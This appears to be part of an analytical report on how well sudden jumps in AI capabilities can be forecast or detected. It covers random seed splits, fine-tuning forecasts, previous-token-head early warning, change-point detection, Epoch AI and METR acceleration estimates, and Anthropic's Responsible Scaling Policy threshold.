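The studies measure error on different scales and differ in too many other ways for a strict ranking. Still, the forecasts for PaLM and GSM8K were the least accurate, and they were based on data that covered the least of the rise. None of the successful forecasts clearly predicted a rise using only models that scored at chance. The cleanest test of forecasting past a break from earlier data is the four-digit addition experiment in *Broken Neural Scaling Laws*, where extrapolation failed until the fit included points from beyond the break.

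Whether the rise has begun also depends on how precisely performance is measured. When small models succeed only occasionally, PassUntil can measure their low success rates. Some of the hardest forecasts can then be based on a rise that has already begun, as the successful forecasts were.

### When identical runs succeed or fail

Almost all of these studies treat a model's score as determined by its size and training, apart from a little noise. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026) show in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* that this can be badly wrong. They trained small transformers to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40 digits, with 200 random seeds at each size. At many sizes the runs fell into two groups, one that had learned to handle longer numbers and one that had not, with few in between.

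As the networks grew, the most common score jumped, while the share of successful runs and their average score mostly rose gradually. The split between successful and failed runs remained when Zhao and colleagues replaced exact match with the highest loss on any token in the answer, so all-or-nothing scoring did not cause it.

An average score can rise smoothly with compute even when the scores of single runs jump. Suppose that each run either fails completely or scores 80 percent, and that more compute only makes success more likely.

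| Compute | Runs that succeed | Average score | Score of the typical run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 1.6% | 0% |
| 2 | 10% | 8% | 0% |
| 4 | 30% | 24% | 0% |
| 8 | 60% | 48% | 80% |
| 16 | 90% | 72% | 80% |

A developer that trains one model at each size has a 62 percent chance of seeing complete failure at 1, 2 and 4 units. Its next model, at 8 units, has a 60 percent chance of scoring 80 percent. If both happen, the developer would see a sharp break between 4 and 8 units, although the probability of success had been rising all along.

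Even a perfect forecast of the average would be of little use here. At 8 units the average is 48 percent, but no run scores that, and the forecast is typically off by 39 points. Zhao and colleagues conclude that a forecaster should predict both the probability that a run succeeds and the score of a successful run.

Estimating that probability takes many runs. In the example, a developer needs nine runs at 4 units to have a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one success, and those runs together use 4.5 times as much compute as one run at 8 units. At 1 unit, the developer needs 149 runs, which together use nearly 19 times as much compute as the run at 8 units.

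Repeated runs may also be no help below a certain size. In the addition experiment, successful runs first appeared when the networks were three layers deep or two attention heads wide. Networks with a single layer never succeeded at any width tested. Some runs succeeded at sizes well below those at which most did, so repeated small runs could have given early warning, but only above that minimum size.

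Average scores are not always smooth either. In a second experiment, Zhao and colleagues trained models on English sentences, some of which favoured the correct grammatical rule for forming questions. When the share of such sentences reached 10 percent, the average score jumped from near zero to about 80 percent. In a counting task, the average fell over some ranges as the networks grew because fewer runs succeeded. The successful runs did not get worse.

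The nearest evidence on whether a frontier model's abilities split in this way comes from Qwen2.5, a family of open models from Alibaba. Zhao and colleagues made 80 copies of the 0.5-billion-parameter version, reset the final layers of each to random values, and trained them further on a mixture of news text and MMLU questions. When the questions made up 10 percent of the mixture, some copies scored near zero on MMLU, while others scored at least 25 percent, the score expected from guessing. Copies of the 1.5-billion-parameter version trained on the same mixture all scored around 25 percent or higher. Nobody has trained a frontier model 80 times to check for such a split.

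This is weaker evidence than 80 separate training runs would provide, because all the copies began with the same knowledge. The copies also failed mostly because they couldn't answer in the required format. But the result shows that the split can occur in a real language model.

The loss on the training text would not reveal which group a run belongs to. Its distribution across 80 seeds had a single smooth peak, even though the loss on MMLU answers was split. Heineman and colleagues use the variation between a run's last saved copies as a low-compute substitute for the variation between seeds. The two were closely related in their tests of models with 1 billion parameters, which suggests that splits were not widespread on those benchmarks. But where runs do split, the last copies of one run will probably all be in the same group, so this measure can miss the split too.

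When a developer's one large model fails a test, the result therefore applies only to that model, not to every model of its size. Another run with the same data and compute might succeed. If ten developers each train a comparable model and each model has a 10 percent chance of acquiring a dangerous ability, the chance that at least one model acquires it is 65 percent.

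## Fine-tuning and internal signals as early warning

Two models can both score at chance on a task even though one is much closer to learning it. No curve fitted to their scores can distinguish them, but a further experiment on the models sometimes can. Patel and colleagues provide a mild example. They measured how well models of only 4 to 90 million parameters predict an expert's solution, and used the results to rank 25 sets of training text by how well a 1-billion-parameter model would perform after training on each. Rankings based on small models' benchmark scores needed about 10,000 times as much compute to be equally accurate.

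Two other approaches try to predict when an ability will appear. Researchers can fine-tune a small model on the task so that the ability appears earlier, or look inside the network for a part that has to form before the ability can.

### Bringing the break forward

In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) studied the hard case in which every available model scores at chance. They fine-tuned models, which means training them further on examples of one task. Scores still stayed flat and then climbed, but the climb began in weaker models than it would have without fine-tuning, and using more examples moved it to weaker models still. A developer can therefore observe the break in models that would otherwise score at chance, and estimate from the trend where it would come without fine-tuning.

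Snell and colleagues describe the score as a flat line with a corner:

score = B + A · max(E − L, 0)

Here *L* is the model's loss on its original training text, *B* is the score at the flat stretch, *A* is the slope after the corner, and *E* is the loss at which the score starts to rise. The position of the corner depends on the number of fine-tuning examples, *D*:

E(D) = C + k · (log D)^α

They fit all the constants at once, using results from many fine-tuning runs. They then set *D* to the number of worked examples in an ordinary prompt, which gives the corner for a model without fine-tuning.

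In a made-up case with α = 1, suppose the corner, where the ability appears, is at a loss of 2.30 after fine-tuning on 32,768 examples, 2.20 after 4,096 and 2.10 after 512. Each eightfold cut in examples lowers the corner by 0.10. Extrapolating two more cuts, to a prompt with eight examples, puts the corner at 1.90. A developer whose best model has a loss of 2.00 has never seen the ability without fine-tuning, but can estimate that the loss must fall by another 0.10 before it appears.

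Snell and colleagues tested this on OpenLLaMA, a family of open models with copies saved throughout training. The 3-billion-parameter model scored at or near chance on four tasks, while the 7- and 13-billion-parameter models eventually did better. Using only the 3-billion-parameter model, they placed the corner within 0.1 nats (the unit of loss when using natural logarithms) of its true position on every task. They then discarded the most heavily trained copies to see how early the forecast still worked. The last column below converts the lead into time, assuming that effective compute grows nearly twelvefold a year.

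| Task | Lead in training compute | Lead in time |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions) | 4.3-fold | 7 months |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 3.9-fold | 7 months |
| CoLA (judging whether sentences are grammatical) | 2.3-fold | 4 months |
| CommonsenseQA (everyday reasoning) | 1.9-fold | 3 months |

Snell and colleagues point out that these leads fall far short of the thousandfold lead that OpenAI reported for an ability that was already improving. They are also the best leads achieved, since each is measured from the earliest successful forecast. On GSM8K, a forecast from a more heavily trained copy narrowly failed.

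In a harder trial, Snell and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 on APPS, a set of difficult programming problems. Without fine-tuning, even the 70-billion-parameter version solved only 0.16 percent of them. The method predicted a corner 0.15 nats beyond that model, which they converted to about 325 billion parameters, with a range of 250 to 500 billion. They had no larger Llama 2 to test this on. Their standard of success would also be loose at that size, since an error of 0.1 nats would change the forecast number of parameters by a factor of two to three.

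*Predicting Emergent Software Engineering Capabilities by Fine-tuning* applies the idea to SWE-bench, which tests models on repairing real software. Fine-tuning raised success rates from 5 percent to as much as 44 percent, and the formula fitted the results from models of 8 and 14 billion parameters with R² of 0.95 and 0.99. A close fit to small fine-tuned models is weaker evidence than a correct forecast for a larger one. Also, a model that succeeds 5 percent of the time before fine-tuning has already begun to improve at the task.

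For a dangerous ability, the main obstacle is getting fine-tuning data. The most informative sets often had only a few hundred examples, but a developer may struggle to find even that many working attacks of a kind no model can yet produce. Snell and colleagues also expect the method to work less well for agents that must combine many skills. They do not know whether fine-tuning speeds up a change inside the model or only brings out an ability it already has. If it only brings out an existing ability, the fine-tuned score matters in its own right, because anyone who obtained the model could fine-tune it too.

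### The previous-token head

Researchers can get early warning of an ability by looking inside a network if they know which internal mechanisms produce it. The best-understood case is induction, the ability to continue a pattern that appeared earlier in the text. If a story has mentioned "Ada Lovelace" and later reaches "Ada" again, a model with induction predicts "Lovelace".

Transformers do this with attention heads, components that determine which earlier tokens the model draws on. A previous-token head in one layer marks each word with the word before it, so "Lovelace" carries the mark "Ada". An induction head in a later layer looks for a word marked with the current word and copies the word it finds. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) reported that induction heads form abruptly, in the same stretch of training in which models get much better at using earlier text, and that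 these heads never form in one-layer models. *Embryology of a Language Model* (2025) likewise lists previous-token heads before induction heads in its stages of training.

The previous-token head appears first, but that alone does not make it a cause of induction. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes an experiment that provides better evidence. When researchers built the previous-token step directly into the attention calculation, induction could form within a single layer.

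Some of the timing is predictable before training even starts. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, found that induction heads form after about

e^13.26 / (B^0.37 · C^0.62)

training steps, where *B* is the number of text sequences per step and *C* is the number of tokens in each. Across models from 50 million to 7 billion parameters, the number of training tokens this predicts had a correlation of 0.986 with the number observed, and model size made no significant difference. But the formula gives the same date to all runs with the same settings.

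### Thirty runs with the same settings

In *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, Howe (2026) used the previous-token head to forecast induction in each run separately. Howe trained 30 two-layer transformers with identical settings and different random seeds on an artificial language in which passages sometimes repeat. A run counted as having induction once repetition improved the model's predictions by at least 2 nats at two checks in a row. Runs met this criterion after 5,650 to 7,400 steps. The alarm went off when the best first-layer head's score for attending to the preceding token reached 0.10.

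The order of the alarms almost exactly matched the order in which the runs gained induction, with a rank correlation of 0.977 (95 percent interval 0.911 to 0.995). The median lead was 975 steps, or about 15 percent of the training up to that point. A rule based on training loss had the same rank correlation, but its median lead was only 50 steps, even though Howe had chosen its threshold with hindsight. At worst, its alarm came 25 steps late. The loss rule ranked the runs well because it detected the rise while it was happening, which leaves a developer almost no time to act. The models also got slightly better at copying before the sharp rise, but this early improvement was almost uncorrelated with the timing of the rise (−0.03).

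Howe turned the alarm into a forecast with a range by measuring how far the forecasts missed in 15 of the runs and using those errors to set the width of a 90 percent interval. The interval was 300 steps wide and contained the event in all 15 remaining runs, although this result is still compatible with a true coverage of only 82 percent. The forecasts were clearly informative, since using the same 300-step interval for every run would have captured only about 17 percent of the events if they had been spread evenly over their range of 1,750 steps.

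Howe then fixed the rule, published it and tested it in new settings. The interval contained the event in 10 of 10 runs with a wider network and less repetition in the text, and in 9 of 10 runs with a new artificial language.

The delay between alarm and event did not stay fixed when the speed of learning changed. It grew 2.27-fold when Howe halved the learning rate, which sets how far each step moves the parameters, and 2.35-fold when Howe halved the number of sequences per step. Across 80 runs, however, the alarm came at a fairly constant fraction of the way to the event, with a median of 84 percent and a range from 74 to 90 percent. Howe therefore replaced the fixed delay with a proportional one, forecasting that the event would come at between 1.11 and 1.36 times the number of steps at the alarm. The event fell within that window in all five runs at a new learning rate.

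The proportional rule is less precise. After an alarm at 5,500 steps, its interval is 1,375 steps wide, more than four times the original width and nearly as wide as the whole range of events in the first 30 runs. Howe has no explanation for the 84 percent. If that figure held in a large training run that gained an ability on day 60, the alarm would come around day 51.

### Runs that cannot succeed

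An early-warning rule is of little use if it also goes off when no new ability is coming, but the rate of false alarms is hard to measure. If the alarm goes off and the run ends without the ability, the alarm may have been false, or the ability may have been about to appear when training stopped. The same problem applies to the runs Zhao and colleagues found that lacked an ability at model sizes where other seeds gained it. An alarm is clearly false only if the run could never have gained the ability.

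Howe therefore built 15 models that should not learn induction. Ten had the same settings as the original 30 but used a language without repetition, where induction would not help. The other five had only one layer, and a one-layer model cannot learn induction. The alarm did not go off for any of the 15.

Howe had expected the previous-token head to form anyway, but it did not, because the language was too simple. Each token depended only on the one before it, so looking back one token further was useful only where passages repeated. The blocked runs had tested the alarm under conditions that favoured it.

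Howe then designed a language in which the next token also depended on the token before the current one, so previous-token heads helped with every prediction, even when nothing repeated. The alarm went off in all ten blocked runs in this language. A developer who had tested only the simpler language would have believed that the rule never gave false alarms.

A combined rule fixed the problem by sounding the alarm only if the previous-token score and the slight early improvement in copying both pass their thresholds at the same check. The copying signal was not adequate alone either, because it set off premature alarms in two of the ten runs that later gained induction. The combined rule produced no false alarms on ten blocked runs in each language. In the harder language, its alarms came in the same order in which the ten successful runs gained induction, with a median lead of 1,900 steps.

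Howe chose the combined rule before running this test, which makes the result more convincing. The rule gave no false alarms in 20 blocked runs, but the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 14 percent. The runs also cover only two artificial languages, and some other competing use for previous-token heads might make the combined rule fail too.

Howe's earlier experiments on grokking show that such rules can fail badly. In grokking, a network memorises its training examples and only much later starts to handle new ones correctly. On one set of arithmetic tasks, no rule gave useful warning while keeping false alarms to 5 percent, because blocked runs showed more signs of progress than successful runs did before they succeeded. On an image task, a rule that combined several signals gave 10,400 steps of warning under familiar settings, but far less when Howe changed the training method.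 The change disrupted the signals that had kept false alarms down.

A more general signal would work without knowledge of the mechanism. Howe tried one based on the overall structure of the network's internal activity, and it first appeared to give 34,200 steps of warning. In a confirmation test, it raised false alarms on new blocked runs, and it turned out that it had mostly been detecting Howe's own changes to the training. Ecologists use a general signal called critical slowing down, in which a system's fluctuations become larger and last longer as it nears a tipping point. *Entropy Collapse* (2025) notes that this signal is absent before first-order transitions, in which a system jumps from one state to another.

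### Larger models and other abilities

Tests of the previous-token head have used models with up to about a billion parameters. In *The Kinetics of Training*, Dong (2026) compared the step at which the head forms with the step at which induction appears in Pythia, a family of open models. In five of the models, induction took about 1.24 times as many steps as the head. Dong then used this fixed ratio to estimate when induction appeared in six other Pythia models, with a median error of 5 percent. The ratio was almost the same in OLMo-1B, which has a different design and training data. It is also close to Howe's 1.19, although Dong used a different threshold. Forecasts based on randomly chosen heads were no better than guessing.

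The 5 percent error is less impressive than it looks because Dong had to estimate by interpolation when induction appeared. In the five Pythia series that Howe examined, it appeared between two consecutive saved copies, the second with twice as much training as the first. Pythia's developers also used the same batch size and sequence length throughout, so Howe concluded that these models can't show whether the method works for individual runs.

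Other abilities may be less regular than induction. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studied Pythia models with 14 to 410 million parameters, using ten seeds for each size. The same ability arrived at very different times in different runs, and some small models never gained it. To find the cause, the researchers took the attention patterns of 16 heads from the first saved copy that had an ability and put them into the copy before it. This recovered most of the improvement, so the earlier copy's attention patterns were mainly what had held it back. But as far as the saved copies could show, the patterns appeared together with the ability, so they explain the jump without giving warning of it.

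A precursor also does not guarantee that a more complex ability will follow. Dong tracked the skill of learning new labels from examples in the prompt, which builds on induction. It appeared after about 3,900 training steps in the 410-million-parameter Pythia model and after about 12,400 in the 160-million one. The 70-million model did not gain it in 143,000 steps. An alarm based on induction would have been false for that model, even though nobody had deliberately blocked the skill.

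Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Language Models Learn and When?*, studied the order in which larger models learn skills. They followed 91 simple tasks through the training of models with 410 million to 13 billion parameters. Some tasks combined others, such as putting a verb into its "-ing" form and then into capitals. Models from different families reached a fixed accuracy on the tasks in a similar order, with an average rank correlation of 0.81, and mostly learned combined tasks after their parts. A developer could therefore watch for the component skills of a dangerous task. If a model learned them, the developer would know that the dangerous task had become more likely, but not when to expect it.

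Liu and colleagues also predicted how accuracy on a combined task changed during training, without testing the model on that task at each stage. They found the tasks that produced the most similar internal activity in the model and used the learning curves for those tasks. The predictions explained 68 to 84 percent of the variation, depending on the model. But they measured internal activity only on questions that the model answered correctly, so the method reconstructs how a model learned something it can already do and cannot yet be used on an ability that no model has.

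For a frontier developer, the hardest part of Howe's method is finding the precursor. Researchers understood how induction works before Howe started, but nobody has a comparable account of how a model finds and exploits a flaw in a browser. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) lists forecasting an emergence threshold from internal variables as an open problem. Howe also needed many complete training runs to calibrate the rule, and could do all 118 language-model runs on one consumer graphics card. A frontier developer can't repeat its largest run like this. It could make blocked runs by removing the relevant text from the training data, but it couldn't be sure they were blocked, because a large model might piece the ability together from other material.

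Changing the training data can also produce an ability that earlier measurements gave no reason to expect. Dong took a 70-million-parameter Pythia model that lacked induction and continued training it on ordinary text mixed with repeated passages. None of the 12 runs in which these passages made up 26 percent of the mixture or less gained induction, but four of five runs at 28 percent did. Dong could also trigger induction at a chosen step by switching to a mixture with more repeated passages, which worked in all ten attempts. Frontier developers also switch training data whenever they move from general training to post-training, so the absence of an alarm during general training provides little evidence about which abilities will appear in post-training.

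## How soon a change in the pace of progress can be recognised

A developer that cannot forecast a break can still try to notice one soon after it begins, a task statisticians call change-point detection. The curve usually plots scores against calendar time, and the break is a change in how fast scores rise from one release to the next. One high score may be luck, so an observer has to wait for more scores while the developer keeps training models.

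### False alarms and delay

Suppose each new model from a developer has scored 1 point more than the last, on average, and at some unknown moment the average gain rises to 2 points. Individual gains vary around the average with a standard deviation of 2 points. A standard detector, the cumulative sum, works like this:

1. For each new model, calculate how much likelier its gain is under the new rate than under the old one, and take the logarithm. With these numbers the result is (gain − 1.5)/4.
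2. Add the result to a running total. If the total falls below zero, reset it to zero.
3. Sound the alarm when the total reaches a chosen level.

A gain of 3.5 points adds 0.5 to the total, and a gain of 0.5 points subtracts 0.25. Once the average gain is 2 points, the total rises by an average of 0.125 per model. This rate is the information per observation, which equals the square of the change in the average gain divided by twice the variance.

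A higher alarm level gives fewer false alarms but a longer wait. In 1971 the mathematician Gary Lorden proved that no detector can avoid this trade-off. When false alarms are rare, the average delay in the worst case is at least about

log(average time between false alarms) / (information per observation)

If the developer accepts one false alarm per 100 releases, the delay is 4.6/0.125, or about 37 releases, which takes about six years at one release every two months. The delay grows with the logarithm of the number of releases per false alarm, so accepting only one false alarm per 10,000 releases would double it. Noise matters more, since halving the standard deviation cuts the delay to a quarter.

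The wait is this long because, in the example, if one model gains an extra 2 points by luck, later models keep them. If luck instead affects only one model's score and the next model returns to the trend, the wait is shorter, because real gains accumulate and noise does not.

### Five releases or thirteen

In that more favourable case, scores rise by 1 point per release along a straight line, and each score falls about 2 points above or below it. Growth then doubles to 2 points per release. The first release after the change scores on average 1 point above the old line, the second 2 points, and so on. The table shows how many standard errors separate the estimated extra growth from zero.

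| Releases since the change | Old line known exactly | Old line estimated from eight releases |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| 3 | 1.9 | 1.1 |
| 5 | 3.7 | 1.6 |
| 8 | 7.1 | 2.3 |
| 13 | 14.3 | 3.1 |

An observer who knows the old line needs five releases to reach three standard errors. The information now grows with each release, and after five it also exceeds the 4.6 needed for one false alarm per 100 releases. An observer who has to estimate the old line from eight earlier releases needs thirteen, because an error in the old slope looks much like a change in slope. Both columns assume that the observer knows when the change began. Searching through many possible dates makes a bend more likely to appear by chance, so it requires still more evidence.

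Testing more often only modestly shortens the time needed to recognise a change of pace. If a developer releases a model every two months, an observer who knows the old trend line needs five releases, or ten months, to recognise the change. If the developer releases a model every month, with half the growth in each, the observer needs eight releases, or eight months.

### One scale for many years of models

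To apply this to AI, an observer needs scores that are comparable across several years. Few benchmarks provide them, because early models score near zero and later ones near 100 percent.

The Epoch Capabilities Index, built by Epoch AI, joins many benchmarks into one scale. According to Lewis (2026), in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, it covers about 50 benchmarks and 200 models, most of which have results on only a minority of the benchmarks. The index assumes that

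score = σ(α · (C − D))

where *C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty and σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1. The constant α is the benchmark's discrimination, meaning how steeply its scores rise with capability. If α is 1, a model 2 units above a benchmark's difficulty scores 88 percent on it, and a model 1 unit below scores 27 percent, so the two models are 3 units apart. A computer finds the values of *C*, *D* and α that best match all the known scores together. The zero point and the size of a unit are conventions. Epoch AI first gave GPT-5 a value of 2.7 and now gives it 150.

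METR's time horizon uses nearly the same formula, with human working time in place of difficulty:

chance of success = σ(α · (log h − log t))

Here *t* is METR's estimate of how long a task takes people, and *h* is the model's horizon, the task length at which it has a 50 percent chance of success. The horizon is 293 minutes for Opus 4.5 and 719 minutes for Opus 4.6. Steady growth in log *h* means exponential growth in *h*, so the horizon rises more and more steeply on a linear scale while the index rises in nearly a straight line.

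Horizon estimates are least precise for the newest models, as METR's very wide range for Sol showed. In November, METR staff reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) that the abilities that matter for AI research are also becoming harder to measure. With noisier scores, it takes longer to tell whether the pace of progress has changed, and this delay is most dangerous when the change is fast.

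### The acceleration of 2024

Epoch AI found that the best score on its index began to rise about 90 percent faster in April 2024, going from about 8 points a year to about 15. Growth in METR's time horizon also sped up, by 40 percent, in October 2024. Epoch AI's data include a model released on 18 November 2025, so it published the finding at least 19 months after the change it dated to April 2024.

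The estimate of the old pace is weak because it relies on data back to December 2021, and Epoch AI warns that values from before 2023 are very uncertain. The exact date of the break is also somewhat uncertain. OpenAI released o1-preview, the first reasoning model, in September 2024, five months after the break in the index and one month before the break in the horizon. Reasoning models work through a problem at length before answering. Epoch AI noted that its test for acceleration assumes a single breakpoint, while a real acceleration might be more gradual. The test would return one date even if progress had picked up over a year.

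Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (16 April 2026) is a more careful study. It covers the index, the logarithm of METR's horizon, a combined mathematics scale, and WeirdML, a test in which models write machine-learning code. For each measure, the researchers fitted eight kinds of curve, from a single straight line to a hyperbola that reaches infinity at a finite date. They fitted each curve to the early data, predicted the next six months of scores, then added one more data point and repeated the process. This imitates real forecasting and penalises curves that fit past data but predict new scores poorly.

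On three of the four measures, two separate straight lines fit best, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. Reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast. Several other accelerating curves fit about as well on individual measures, so Epoch AI could not give a precise growth rate. More frequent releases could have looked like faster progress, so the researchers also drew straight lines between record-setting models and compared daily values, which led to the same conclusion.

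WeirdML showed no acceleration. It allows a model only five attempts and no outside tools, a setting that recent training has not targeted. It also has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, which makes a break hard to detect. The three measures that sped up are weighted heavily toward mathematics and programming, where a computer can check answers and developers have focused their training. The acceleration may therefore not extend to abilities such as planning a laboratory procedure.

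A developer can use paired lines without searching for the date of a possible break, because it knows when it changes its training method. It can start a new line as soon as the method changes, although it still needs several models to estimate the slope.

### A further acceleration at Anthropic

In November 2026, METR reported a further change in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), for which a small team worked with internal data and staff interviews for eleven weeks. The main measure was AECI, Anthropic's own version of Epoch AI's index. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) reports that scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable choices of method gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. Bot Mutiny's *METR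 Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the figure fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores might have been too low, or that its models might be less closely tuned to benchmarks than other developers' models.

| Change | Estimated size | Time from the change to publication |
|---|---|---|
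| Epoch AI's index, April 2024 | 1.9 times | At least 19 months |
| METR's time horizon, October 2024 | 1.4 times | At least 13 months |
| Anthropic's index, October 2025 | 1.9 times | 13 months |

These gaps arose partly because nobody ran the tests every month, and a more watchful observer might have noticed the change sooner. But an early conclusion would have been much less certain, as Anthropic's two-line fit at the launch of Mythos Preview in April 2026 showed.

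Part of the difficulty was that a single jump looks like a steeper slope at first. By Anthropic's figures, the line through its earlier leading models rose 13.6 points a year, and Mythos Preview stood 5.8 points above it. Opus 4.7, a smaller model released soon afterwards, was only 1 point above the line, within the usual scatter. If Mythos Preview was a one-off jump and the pace never changed, total growth half a year after the start of the new period would be 12.6 points instead of 6.8, or 1.85 times the old rate. The ratio would fall to 1.43 after a year and 1.21 after two, whereas a real change of slope would not fade in this way.

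METR's estimate of 1.9 after a year is higher than such a jump would produce. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the public models alone could still be explained by a step at Mythos and an unchanged pace, but unreleased internal models rule that out and raise the estimate from about 1.7, the figure in Anthropic's Haiku system card, to 1.9. Outsiders who see only released models may therefore recognise a change later than the developer does. A combination of a jump and a faster pace remains possible. In *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), the forum user dprkay redrew the graph and found that a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one also fits the data well.

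### Lewis's objection to the units

Saying that progress has doubled in pace requires comparing gains at different levels of ability. A thermometer allows this because a rise of one degree is the same amount of warming anywhere on the scale. Lewis argues that no measure of AI capability has this property. A higher score usually means a better model, but it does not show how much better.

Small changes to a scale can create or remove a break. Suppose the best model scores 100, 104, 108, 116 and 124 in successive half-years. The pace of progress seems to double after the third score. But if each point above 108 represents half as much ability as a point below it, the rescaled scores are 100, 104, 108, 112 and 116, and the break disappears. Both scales put the models in the same order, so ranking the models cannot show which scale is right.

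The S-shaped curve sets the size of the intervals in Epoch AI's index. Lewis notes that a nearly straight curve fits the benchmark data just as well, explaining 86.8 percent of the variation against 86.4 percent for the S-shaped curve. But he considers this a minor problem, since the broad trend would look much the same with either curve. His main concern is that the benchmarks change along with the models.

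Around 2024, researchers released many new tests of mathematics, programming and multi-step reasoning, which suited the new reasoning models especially well. The fitting procedure would count some of that advantage as higher general capability. Lewis found that benchmarks released from 2024 on had about 1.5 times the average discrimination of older ones, or about twice when he turned off the part of the procedure that pulls those values towards zero. The acceleration might then partly reflect a scale that had come to favour the strengths of the newest models.

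METR's horizon could have the same fault for a related reason. The easiest quarter of its tasks are mostly very short software actions, and most of the rest are longer tasks that chain many actions together. As with exact match, chaining turns a small improvement per step into a large one on the whole task, so scores should climb faster once models reach the longer tasks. Lewis points out that the horizon began to grow faster when scores passed about 25 percent, where the short tasks give way to the long ones.

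He also cites the odd result that Opus 4.6's time horizon falls by about a quarter if the data are edited so that it passes all the short tasks it failed. This happens because a single S-shaped curve has to fit both short and long tasks. The added successes make the curve steeper, so it crosses 50 percent at a shorter task length. Since a model's time horizon can fall when its performance improves, it is an unreliable basis for claims about the slope of the capability trend.

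If Lewis is right, the index and the horizon do not confirm each other, because both began using reasoning tests on reasoning models at about the same time. WeirdML also fits his account, because it is a single benchmark with low discrimination and shows no acceleration. But he calls his evidence far from conclusive. New benchmarks may have become more discriminating while capabilities also accelerated, and the index may have separated the two effects correctly.

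### Replies, and what survives them

One commenter on Lewis's essay wrote that nearly everyone who works on these metrics already agrees with him. Another replied that the index and the horizon express the same thing in different units, so linear growth in one is exponential growth in the other. Lewis says much the same, and it explains why the two graphs look so different, but it does not show that either scale has equal intervals.

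A third commenter observed that temperature was not simple to measure either. Scientists and engineers choose a practical outcome, find measurements that predict it and keep checking the link. On this view, people should ask how likely a model is to help someone make a new virus, rather than try to measure its general capability. Lewis recommends something similar. This is good advice for most capability thresholds, which concern particular dangers that a developer can test for directly. It doesn't work for a threshold defined by the general pace of progress, because applying that threshold requires a measure of general capability.

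Some claims about pace do not depend on the units used to measure capability. If one developer took a year to move from level A to level B and a rival later took six months, the rival was faster on any scale that ranks models correctly. But this comparison works only for levels that another developer has already reached, where the follower may have had an easier path, so it is of little use for judging pace at the frontier.

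Lewis thinks economic measures may be the least bad summary because money has clear units, but they can also mislead. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd reports that the revenue of frontier companies (excluding Google's Gemini) grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold in early 2026. But OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold, so total growth would speed up as Anthropic's share rose even if neither company accelerated. Similarly, the trend in the best score across developers can turn upward when a faster-improving developer overtakes the leader, even if both improve at a steady rate. Studying one developer avoids that error but makes the result more sensitive to quirks in that developer's scores. METR named Anthropic's comparatively slow earlier growth as one possible reason its estimate was too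 high.

Lewis's account of 2024 does not apply directly to the acceleration of 2025 and 2026, because reasoning models were already established by then. A further shift in benchmarks towards programming could still have had a similar effect. METR cautioned that the index may not reflect broader, less clearly defined work. The evidence indicates that progress has sped up on tasks with checkable answers, but the size of the increase depends on the scale used to measure it.

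### A threshold defined by a doubled rate

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) turns that size into a trigger. Version 3.4, which took effect on 8 July, has a threshold for automated research and development. Anthropic considers it crossed if its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a cost within a factor of five. It also counts a "dramatic acceleration" of AI progress, which has to meet these conditions:

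- Anthropic observes or expects twice the earlier rate of progress in aggregate AI capabilities.
- The rate is double both what Anthropic would expect and the fastest it has seen over at least three model generations, in each case without significant AI contributions to the research.
- Automation of research could plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, as opposed to more staff or computing power, so that the trend seems likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

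A footnote defines doubling as two years of baseline progress in one year. If compute and algorithms each improve threefold in a normal year, effective compute grows ninefold, and a doubled rate would mean about 81-fold growth in a year. Effective compute has a true zero, so its ratios are meaningful. But as Lewis notes, a model with ten times the effective compute is not necessarily ten times as capable, and the policy concerns capabilities.

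The choice of baseline greatly affects what counts as a doubling of pace. On Epoch AI's index, doubling the pace before April 2024 would mean 16 points a year, which progress in 2024 and 2025 had almost reached. Doubling the later pace would mean 30 points a year. METR used the more demanding baseline, comparing recent progress with the period from March 2024 to October 2025.

Anthropic has revised the wording of its threshold twice. Version 3.0, from February, described compressing two years of 2018–2024 progress into one year. Readers could take this to mean doubling researchers' productivity, so in April Anthropic clarified that it meant the rate of progress itself. The July revision addressed a harder case, in which AI greatly speeds up research but other factors slow it down, leaving overall progress steady. Anthropic decided that this would not cross the threshold, because the steady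 trend might continue. It admitted that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". Version 3.4 was still the latest on 6 November, according to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026).

### Just below two

Anthropic's estimates of how much AI speeds up its research have been close to the twofold threshold. In the public version of its August risk report, the company put the speed-up at less than double. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic was less certain in the private version. Its central estimate there was just below two. The company thought this was more likely too high than too low, but also called a factor above two plausible. METR calculated from figures in that version that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97.

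METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but adds that they may plausibly have crossed the early-warning threshold by then. METR published the review on 5 November, almost four months after that date. In May it had already criticised the previous risk report for relying on a small staff survey and for overlooking the possibility that AI could speed up research well before fully automating it. METR (2026) recommended that Anthropic report indicators that would show progress earlier.

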